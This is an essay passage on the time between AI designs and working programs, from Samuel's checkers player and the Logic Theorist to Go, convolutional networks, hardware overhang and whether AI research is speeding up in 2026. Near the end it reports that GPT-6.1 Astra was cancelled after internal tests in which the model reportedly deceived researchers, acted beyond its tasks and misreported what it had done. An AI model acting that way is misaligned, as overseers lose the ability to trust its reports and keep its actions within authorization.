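Arthur Samuel had the idea for his checkers program while he was a professor at the University of Illinois, from 1946 to 1949. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, he wanted the program to beat the world champion to show what computers could do, but he didn't finish it there, perhaps because the university's computer wasn't ready. His first working program ran on IBM's 701 in 1952. He moved it to the 704 in 1954, had a learning version in 1955, and showed the program on television on 24 February 1956.

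There is no dated design from Samuel's time at Illinois, so three to six years is the time from his idea for a checkers program to a working one. By 1952 he didn't need a design of his own. He credited Shannon's chess paper with the general method and called his basic program quite similar to Strachey's. The basic playing routine took only 1,100 instructions, compared with 2,150 for the two learning methods together.

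In the first method, *rote learning*, the program saved positions from its games along with the scores its search had given them. If a three-ply search ended at a saved position whose score came from an earlier three-ply search, the new score was worth six plies. In the second, *generalization*, the program changed the weights in its evaluation function. It used 16 terms at a time, dropped those that didn't help and tried others. In 42 games it made 1,039 sets of adjustments. Samuel thus had a program find the weights by experiment, as Shannon had wanted to do for chess.

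Shannon wrote in 1953 that everybody talked about game-playing machines that learn but nobody did anything about them. Samuel had one running within about two years. He reported that a program could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it, though how impressive that is depends on how well that person played.

The reputation of Samuel's checkers program soon exceeded its playing strength. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom an IBM publication called a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook later analysed the game. Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966. He made an elementary mistake in a drawn position, and when Samuel's program also made a mistake a few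 moves later, he failed to take advantage of it. Nealey won a rematch by post with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight.

Many people nevertheless concluded that computers had solved checkers, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. When Schaeffer asked why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his application to work on it, an official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Chinook took the world title in 1994, after the champion withdrew because of illness, 45 to 48 years after Samuel set out to beat the champion. An exaggerated demonstration probably lengthened that delay.

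### The Logic Theorist by hand and by machine

Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theorist had the shortest delay of the early programs. To prove a formula, it first tried to produce it by replacing the variables in an axiom or earlier theorem (*substitution*). If that failed, it looked for a known statement of the form "p implies q" in which q matched the formula, and tried to prove p (*detachment*). To prove "p implies r", it could also prove either "p implies q" or "q implies r" directly and make the other a new problem (*chaining*).

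One evening in January 1956, Simon gathered his wife, his three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students and gave each of them a card. According to his memoirs, quoted in *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), each person carried out one subroutine or supplied one part of the memory when called on, and together they proved the theorems he gave them.

Newell and Simon considered the program "completely specified" by May. Stanford's library catalogues their paper, *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), under 12 July, and the program produced its first proof on a computer in August. The delay was therefore three months from the specification, and about eight months from the first hand simulation the previous December.

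However, the program that ran in August differed slightly from the one on paper. The published version used an invented notation that no computer could run, and Shaw's version for JOHNNIAC used a new language, IPL-II. The original apparently did not run until 70 years after publication, when *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reported an interpreter for it.

Their work is also a good test of what a hand simulation proves. Moews found operations that the original program used but never defined. He also found that one routine could run forever when it replaced a variable with an expression containing the same variable. If p becomes "p or q", the new expression still contains p, so the routine replaces it again. Simon's family and students evidently avoided this loop, so they must have understood what the rule was for, as Turing did when he skipped calculations in his game against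 Glennie. The original program is a little over 400 lines long, and a version written for a real computer in 1963 is nearly 3,000.

The team had several advantages over people writing chess programs. RAND, where Shaw worked, already had the JOHNNIAC computer, and the machine's programming tools were improving quickly. According to hopl.info, most people still gave it instructions as plain numbers in 1954, Jules Schwartz wrote its first assembler in 1955, and Shaw wrote an improved one in 1956. The team still needed a language for handling lists, so they created IPL.

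On JOHNNIAC the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. The logician Hao Wang quoted the program's authors as saying that most of the failures came from limits on time or space (Wang (1960)). At least one theorem, 2.13, could not be proved by the program's methods at all. Wang's own program, which used a systematic procedure instead of imitating people, proved all of the book's 200 or so theorems of this kind in a few minutes of computing on a 704.

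In an earlier paper, also called *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) reran the 1963 version and got 16 proofs in 23 attempts, close to the original success rate. That agreement is weak evidence, because Moews later found that the 1963 code has a faulty chaining rule and doesn't always produce valid proofs. The program used that rule to prove theorem 2.13, which it shouldn't have been able to prove, although the faulty step happens to hold in that case.

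In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh calls the Logic Theorist the first in a series of celebrated demonstrations of methods that worked only in very specific situations. The program worked very well on textbook logic, but its successor, the General Problem Solver, was disappointing on other problems. The three-month delay therefore applies to proving theorems in elementary logic, not to general problem solving.

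### Machine translation, 1949 to 1954

In July 1949 Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation sent about 200 people a memorandum called "Translation". He suggested that a machine might treat a foreign text as a coded version of an English one, and choose between the meanings of a word from the words on either side. On 7 January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York an IBM 701 program that translated Russian sentences into English.

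Weaver's memorandum was not a design, because it contained no dictionary or grammar and nobody could have coded it. The linguist Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, took up the problem after a conference at MIT in June 1952, so the project took at most about 19 months. The other three years between the memorandum and the demonstration passed before anyone at Georgetown worked on the problem.

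The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. The rules could swap two words, choose between two translations based on a neighbouring word, and omit or insert words. An operator who knew no Russian typed in more than 60 sentences, and the computer printed a translation of each within seconds. This showed that a computer could look up words, change their order and resolve some ambiguities without human help.

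The translation demonstration did not show that the method would work on a text the programmers hadn't seen. They had chosen the sentences to suit the vocabulary and rules, much as Prinz's users had to choose chess problems in which castling didn't matter. A real translator would need tens of thousands of words, and each new word can add ambiguities. We can therefore infer little about how many rules a full vocabulary would need from the six that worked for 250 words.

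Dostert predicted that machines might translate in important fields within three to five years. In 1966, twelve years after the demonstration, ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most US funding soon stopped. Getting from Weaver's idea to a small demonstration took less time than it had in chess, but machine translation then took about half a century to become generally useful.

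### Go and convolutional networks

By about 1968, the American researcher Albert Zobrist had a Go program that played complete games and could beat beginners. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The interval of about 48 years resembles the second chess delay, the 40 years from a first full game to the defeat of the champion, though Zobrist's program was not a design for AlphaGo.

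A typical Go position offers about 250 moves, so a full four-ply search covers 3.9 billion positions, about 2,600 times as many as in chess. Faster computers alone could not have solved the problem, because Go players also lacked a formula for judging an unfinished position. Counting the pieces gives a decent first estimate in chess, but Go stones are all alike and their value depends on what surrounds them.

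In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann described a Go program that judged a move by playing out many random games after it and counting the wins. In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined random games with a search tree that grew fastest where the results looked best, and programs improved quickly. The first 38 years of the delay therefore passed before anyone had a search method that worked well. AlphaGo later added neural networks that suggested moves and estimated the winner. In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19.

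AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every place on a board or image. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained such a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes, with an error rate of about 5%. They used backpropagation, a method that works backwards from the errors in a network's output to find how each weight contributed to them. Paul Werbos had described backpropagation in his 1974 thesis, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had made it well known in 1986.

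In 2012 a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a contest to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. LeCun's 1989 network had already done the job it was built for, with no measurable delay. The 23 years between the two networks, which people often cite as the delay of deep learning, were the time it took to extend the method to a much harder job.

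| | 1989 network | 2012 network |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Adjustable weights | about 10,000 | 60 million |

Nobody had a labelled collection of photographs that large before about 2009, and the 2012 network needed almost a week of training on two graphics processors. Training methods had also improved since 1989. When Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022, newer methods cut its errors on the same images by about 60%. Data, hardware and ideas therefore all contributed to the delay, though the digit experiment doesn't measure how much each mattered for photographs.

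### The Gödel machine and the research intern

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber published his design for a *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that the change will help it achieve its goals more than continuing to search would. Nobody is known to have built a full Gödel machine that usefully improved itself. To prove that a change helps, the machine needs a formal description of itself and its surroundings, and nobody can currently produce such a proof for most useful changes to real software. In practice, the design is close to an unbounded solution, one that assumes unlimited computing power.

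In May 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It drops the original Gödel machine's requirement to prove that a change will help before making it. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it change its own program, tests the result on programming tasks and keeps any version that still works. Its score on the SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying language model.

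This does not demonstrate Schmidhuber's machine, because proof was the main part of his design. The machine has still not been demonstrated, though counting this as a demonstration would give a delay of 22 years.

OpenAI's delay was short, but the company started from a goal rather than a design. On 28 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors. He said the company might completely fail to reach it. The announcement included no test for success. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

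According to the news site Help Net Security, more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and reported the result, so this is much weaker evidence than a tournament game against an outside opponent. The ten months are also weak evidence of how long such a system takes to develop, because a company can set its target after it has done most of the work.

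### Wissner-Gross's comparison of algorithms and datasets

In the short 2016 essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six AI breakthroughs.

| Breakthrough | Dataset | Algorithm | Age of dataset | Age of algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 1991 | hidden Markov model, 1984 | 3 | 10 |
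| Deep Blue, 1997 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | NegaScout, 1983 | 6 | 14 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 2005 | statistical translation, 1988 | 0 | 17 |
| Watson wins the quiz *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 2010 | mixture of experts, 1991 | 1 | 20 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 2010 | convolutional network, 1989 | 4 | 25 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 2013 | Q-learning, 1992 | 2 | 23 |

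The algorithms were 18 years old on average, while the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of good datasets may hold AI back more than a lack of algorithms, and that people could speed up progress by building datasets.

His dates for the algorithms are hard to defend. NegaScout is a refinement of alpha-beta pruning, which predates 1983 and builds on Shannon's minimax search. If we date Deep Blue's method from Shannon's talk, translation from Weaver's memorandum, and image recognition from the neocognitron, a Japanese forerunner of convolutional networks from 1980, the average age rises to about 32 years. Later dates are just as reasonable. GoogLeNet's arrangement of layers was new in 2014, and DeepMind first described its version of Q-learning in 2013. Changing only those two of his dates lowers the average to between 10 and 11 years.

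The Deep Blue entry has a worse problem, since the grandmaster games mainly helped the machine choose its opening moves. Deep Blue's speed came from special chips, and the table has no column for hardware. Leaving Deep Blue out hardly changes the averages (19 years for algorithms and two for datasets), but a hardware column would probably have shown short gaps in several other rows as well.

Google collected its translation data in the year of the breakthrough, so the gap between the data and the breakthrough was necessarily zero. Anything a team builds or gathers specially for a project, such as a dataset, chip or code, will be new when the project succeeds, while the general ideas it borrows will be old.

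Wissner-Gross also picked all six cases, and all are successes. A fair test would include large datasets that led to nothing for decades. The order was reversed for Samuel's checkers program, whose data came before its algorithm. The program learned from games in *Lee's Guide*, a manual from the 1890s, which had been in print for about 60 years before anyone wrote an algorithm that could learn from them.

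## What the chess delays can and cannot tell us about AI timing

Writers on AI have used chess to argue about when machines will be able to do other things. Some cite it to show that people can know how to solve a problem in principle and still be decades from solving it in practice. Others ask whether chess programs were delayed by a lack of computers or a lack of ideas, and others use past delays as a guide to future ones.

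### Poe, Shannon and the 47 years

In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), the writer Edgar Allan Poe tried to explain the Turk, a supposed chess automaton that the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting in American cities. He concluded, correctly, that it had a person inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess. Pollin (1997) reprints the passage in *April 1836 (Texts)*. Poe could imagine gears carrying out a calculation, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because every step follows from the data. But he argued that no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. Different spectators would advise different moves, and the opponent's free choice would upset any sequence built into the machine. Poe thought one could prove this mathematically, without inspecting the Turk.

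Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of AI, uses Poe's essay as an example in Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*. He credits Poe with noticing the real difficulty, the huge number of possible continuations, but calls the conclusion "entirely wrong". Shannon could describe an unbounded solution because he had the idea of a search tree, which Poe lacked. Even then, Yudkowsky writes, "you might still be 47 years away from a bounded solution", meaning one that runs on a real computer. The 47 years run from Shannon's publication in 1950 to Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

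This combines a claim about understanding with a claim about time. The claim about understanding is that someone who can't describe how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is still confused about what the work consists of. Any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one, so a problem that nobody could solve with unlimited computing power has no practical solution either. Yudkowsky uses the example to defend a way of studying AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nobody can yet write a program that would be reliably benevolent even on an unlimited computer, so he thinks it is worth studying the problem for imaginary computers first.

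The early chess designs support this part of the argument fairly well. Shannon's type A program left little to invent, and other people got it running. His type B program and I. J. Good's plan each gave a name to something that nobody could yet compute, and both stalled there. (Bernstein got part of type B running by substituting a definite list of questions.)

The test should ask whether anyone can score an answer, even if nobody can explain how a program will find it. Language models pass this test. Engineers trained them to predict the next word of a text, and the models turned out to be able to translate, summarize and write programs before anyone had a theory of how they did it. The engineers could not explain why good prediction would bring these other abilities, but they could state the task they had set, which was to find the network whose predictions score best. On an unlimited computer,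 one could do this by trying every network up to a given size. This test is weaker than the contrast between Poe and Shannon suggests, but alignment still fails it, because nobody has a formula that scores an AI system's conduct as checkmate scores a game.

The claim about time is much weaker. Shannon's paper described both a solution that required unbounded computation and a program meant for real machines, so there was no delay between the two designs. A program first played a full game about seven years after publication. The 47 years run until the world title, which came much later than working play.

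The title is also the wrong end point for perfect play, the problem that exhaustive search solves. Deep Blue didn't play perfectly, and nobody has yet worked out whether White can force a win from the starting position. (In draughts, Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.) The starting date is also debatable. Babbage wrote in his 1864 memoirs that he had concluded an automaton could play any game of skill, and Zermelo's theorem on chess dates from 1913. Counting from Zermelo, it took 84 years to beat the world champion, and perfect play has still not been achieved after 113 years.

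None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who wrote only that one *might* be 47 years away, and a single example is enough to support that. It would be a mistake to use 47 years as an estimate for other problems, since the same gap was zero for noughts and crosses and has not yet closed for the Gödel machine.

Poe also made a less noticed claim about timing. In the Southern Literary Messenger, he took the Turk's occasional losses as evidence that it wasn't a pure machine. He reasoned that once someone had discovered how to make a machine play chess, making it win every game would be no harder in principle, and no inventor would leave such a machine unfinished. This is nearly right for exhaustive search, where one procedure finds the best move in every position, but it was badly wrong for programs that run on real computers. The first ones lost to novices, and it took 40 years for a program to beat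 the world champion. Simon and Newell made a milder version of the same mistake when they predicted it would happen within ten years.

### Would late software find fast computers waiting?

In 1965, three years before his chess plan, Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers tried to predict when this would happen from computer speeds. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out the usual reasoning that processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, that the software will probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060.

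The weak step is the one from computers to software, and the two men asked what happens if software comes last. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a summary of their talk, describes two cases. If software is easy, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as anyone can afford a large enough computer. Its makers will have little computing power left for extra copies, and further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If software is hard, computers will keep improving long after they are fast enough. When someone finally finds the missing idea, the AI's makers can run many copies, or a much faster version, almost at once. This surplus computing power is called the hardware overhang.

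Its size is easy to estimate. If the software arrives T years after computers became fast enough, and affordable computing power doubles every d years, the makers have

2^(T/d)

times as much as they need. With a doubling every two years, software that is ten years late has 32 times the necessary computing power, and software that is 20 years late has about 1,000 times. A late arrival is therefore a sudden one, and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an intelligence explosion that comes late but starts gradually.

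Chess had a small hardware overhang from the start. MANIAC I could have played the full game four plies deep in 1952 if anyone had thought of alpha-beta pruning. The first full game came in 1957, on a machine only about four times as fast. Each extra ply multiplies the work by five or six even with good pruning, so the added speed wasn't enough to search one ply deeper.

*Measuring hardware overhang* puts the later overhang at two to three orders of magnitude. Hippke's experiments with Stockfish suggest that a 1994 desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level with 2016 software. These results are the best evidence from chess for Shulman and Sandberg's argument, because they show that usable computing power can go unnoticed for 20 years. But there was no sudden jump when the software arrived. By 2016, ordinary chess programs had been ahead of the best humans for about ten years.

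A jump requires performance to stay poor until the last piece of software is in place. Chess programs never depended on one last piece, because even a program with a crude search can play. It also plays better on a faster computer, so programmers used each new machine as it came. Alpha-beta pruning, transposition tables and better evaluation each added further strength. A graph of the result in a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows chess ratings rising in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially.

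The post uses the graph to question Good's intelligence explosion, since exponential effort produced only linear gains. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. An Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning. A program that gains 43 points a year, the long-run average for chess, multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(43/400), or about 1.28, every year, so its progress is exponential when measured in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence or of economic value.

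Go fits the overhang argument better, because its programs stayed weak for decades and improved quickly once Coulom found a good search method in 2006. But AlphaGo's victory came ten years later and also required neural networks.

Sandberg argues that software progress is slow because insights come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't replace 1,000 people working for ten. We can't learn much about this from early chess programs, because so few people worked on them. With a hundred people on the problem, someone might well have thought of alpha-beta pruning in 1950. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano proposed the matches to learn how easily people can improve software when the hardware doesn't change. His proposal grew out of a discussion with Shulman.

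The leading AI companies probably have little idle computing power today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while experiments took the rest. That looks more like Sandberg's gradual case. But a company could stop its experiments and use that computing power to run copies of a new system instead. The number of copies it could run would depend on how much computing power each one needs.

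### Past delays as a base rate

We can estimate how likely a published design for a new AI capability is to run within five years from a base rate, the share of similar past designs that did. Four of the ten early chess designs were made to run by their own authors within five years, which gives 40%. An advantage of this estimate is that it doesn't depend on the author's enthusiasm.

With ten cases, however, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the ten designs were independent, and they weren't. Turing taught Prinz, Bernstein visited Shannon, and McCarthy advised both Bernstein and Kotok. The designers also relied on the same few computers and lacked the same knowledge of how to prune a search.

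Adding cases from outside chess doesn't help much, because the delays vary widely. The Logic Theorist took three months from specification to first proof, while Go took about 48 years from a first full game to the defeat of a top player, almost 200 times as long. Different choices of cases and end points can produce nearly any base rate. People also tend to remember the famous successes, which shortens the average delay, and to measure them up to a famous victory, which lengthens it, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

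Chess is also an unusual subject. *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working paper, contrasts chess, which is finite and has exact rules, with natural language, whose rules are open-ended and whose objectives are diffuse. Language models got around the missing rules by learning from text, where the program can predict a word and check its prediction against the word that actually comes next. A lack of exact rules therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a capability will take longer than chess did.

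A quick and easy way to score attempts therefore seems to matter more than fixed rules. Programming has this to some extent, because a computer can run tests on the code, but it may take years to learn whether a research question was a good choice. A base rate from chess is therefore more useful for tasks like programming. Even for those tasks, the delay estimated from chess needs to be shortened, because few people had access to a computer in 1950.

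Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, objects to this way of reasoning and wants forecasters to look for underlying causes instead of drawing analogies with past events. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. As the team withdrew a control rod in steps, the neutron level rose after each step and then levelled off. Fermi understood the physics and announced that after the last step it would keep climbing, whereas anyone going by the graph would have expected it to level off again. Each neutron now eventually led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons, so the level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

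If AI systems come to do much of the work of improving AI, k could pass 1 in a similar sense, and earlier delays would be a poor guide to later ones. Nobody could have foreseen this from the chess delays, because Deep Blue's skill at chess contributed nothing to the design of a successor.

But nobody understands AI research the way Fermi understood neutrons, as Yudkowsky admits. In chess, people who reasoned about causes made no better predictions than people who used analogies. Simon and Newell had thought harder than almost anyone about how a chess program should work, and their forecast was off by 30 years. A straight line drawn in 1984 through 17 years of tournament ratings would have come within about five years of Deep Blue's victory. I would put more weight on a measured trend in the capability itself, where there is one, than on an average of old delays or a theory without numbers.

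### The parts of the delay in 2026

For a capability in 2026, the two-part split of the chess delays needs a third part, the time from the demonstration to the public release. With P for the date of the release, and S, M and R for the design, the machine and the run as before,

delay to the public = (M − S) + (R − M) + (P − R)

Most projects no longer have to wait for a computer. Anyone with a credit card can rent one within minutes, and Hogarth trained his chess engine on a PC at home.

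Designs that need more computing power than anyone has yet assembled still have to wait. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, a design that needs ten times today's largest training run has to wait about a year and a half, and one that needs 100 times, three years. Between MANIAC I in March 1952 and the first IBM 704s at the end of 1955, computer speed rose about fourfold. At that pace a tenfold increase took six years, so the modern wait is about a quarter as long. But much of today's growth comes from companies buying more chips every year, and their budgets can't grow at that rate forever.

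The time from machine to demonstration has changed even more, at least the part spent writing code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools in May 2026. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, because someone still has to decide what to build and whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while technical workers in a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

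Faster coding can only shorten the part of a delay spent coding. Bernstein's program ran about eight years after Shannon's talk, but only one or two years after the 704 became available. An agent that wrote the whole program in an afternoon would have saved only those one or two years, unless it had also designed a program that could run on MANIAC.

Testing has become harder. About 50 games are enough to show that one chess program is 100 rating points stronger than another, and two programs can play them overnight. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its instructions once in 1,000 tasks. A company testing for this would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If each task takes the agent a day, that is more than eight years of running time. The company can run thousands of copies in parallel, but a person or another program has to go through the records and recognize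 the failure.

In the 1950s, a first run such as Prinz's became public about as soon as an article could be written and printed. A company in 2026 can hold back a system that already works. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a month after its predecessor, but dropped the plan at the end of September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the model reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model fell short of safety standards.

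OpenAI confirmed the decision without giving a new date. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding tasks less often, but had not reached the required level in staying within its authorization or in telling users what it had done. So P − R can now be as long as a company chooses, and in this case it has no known end.

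One could object that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't finished. If the design called for an agent that stays within its authorization, the model didn't meet the design, and R hasn't happened yet. Bernstein's program also ran before it worked properly. I think this objection is right for anyone asking when *trustworthy* agents will arrive, but the earlier date is the relevant one for someone asking when a laboratory will have the capability, with its benefits and dangers.

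New delays are harder to measure than the old ones because companies now seldom publish designs that an outsider could build from. Shannon, Prinz and the Los Alamos group published their methods. Outsiders may now hear of a demonstration only when the company releases the system or cancels it. A historian working from public records would often have P but not S or R.

### Whether AI research is speeding up

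All three parts of the delay would shrink together if AI systems made AI research itself much faster. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close that is. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating on its own, with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is a product of three numbers, and it plays the same role as Fermi's k:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

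The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. "Efficiency" means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, and one unit is a 2.7-fold increase. They use 1 for the first number because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last because a model trained with 2.7 times as much effective computing power scores about 6.5 points higher. The middle number must then be more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

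Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's work is only one input to research, so the true number is probably lower. On this evidence, AI does not yet speed up its own development enough for progress to accelerate without outside help.

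The 9% result is less reassuring than it looks because it is an average over the whole period. If all of the gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% a point (4^(1/8) ≈ 1.19), which is over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising and don't rule out passing the threshold soon. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't devote that much more of its computing power to the agents unless it found them useful, although the report doesn't include the initial share.

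Computing power may still hold research back. Better algorithms seem to help most on large computers, and Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further improvement adds nothing until someone builds a bigger computer. Chess engines behave somewhat like this, since the best modern ones lose much of their advantage on very slow machines. If AI research is similar, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run short of useful things to do.

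Any acceleration may also be uneven across tasks. AI systems improve fastest where they can check their own results, including in much of the work of speeding up a training program. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to take off in the near term. Someone who saw AI systems improve rapidly in mathematics and programming could then infer too much about everything else, the same mistake people made in the 1960s when they thought Samuel's program had left no work to do on checkers.

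Forecasters have disagreed widely about AI timing. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different events and Clark had nine more months of progress to consider.

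A forecast that is right about the technology could still be off by years if the machines don't get built. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. Cheap rented computers had removed the wait for a machine, but these lost projects bring some of it back for the largest models.
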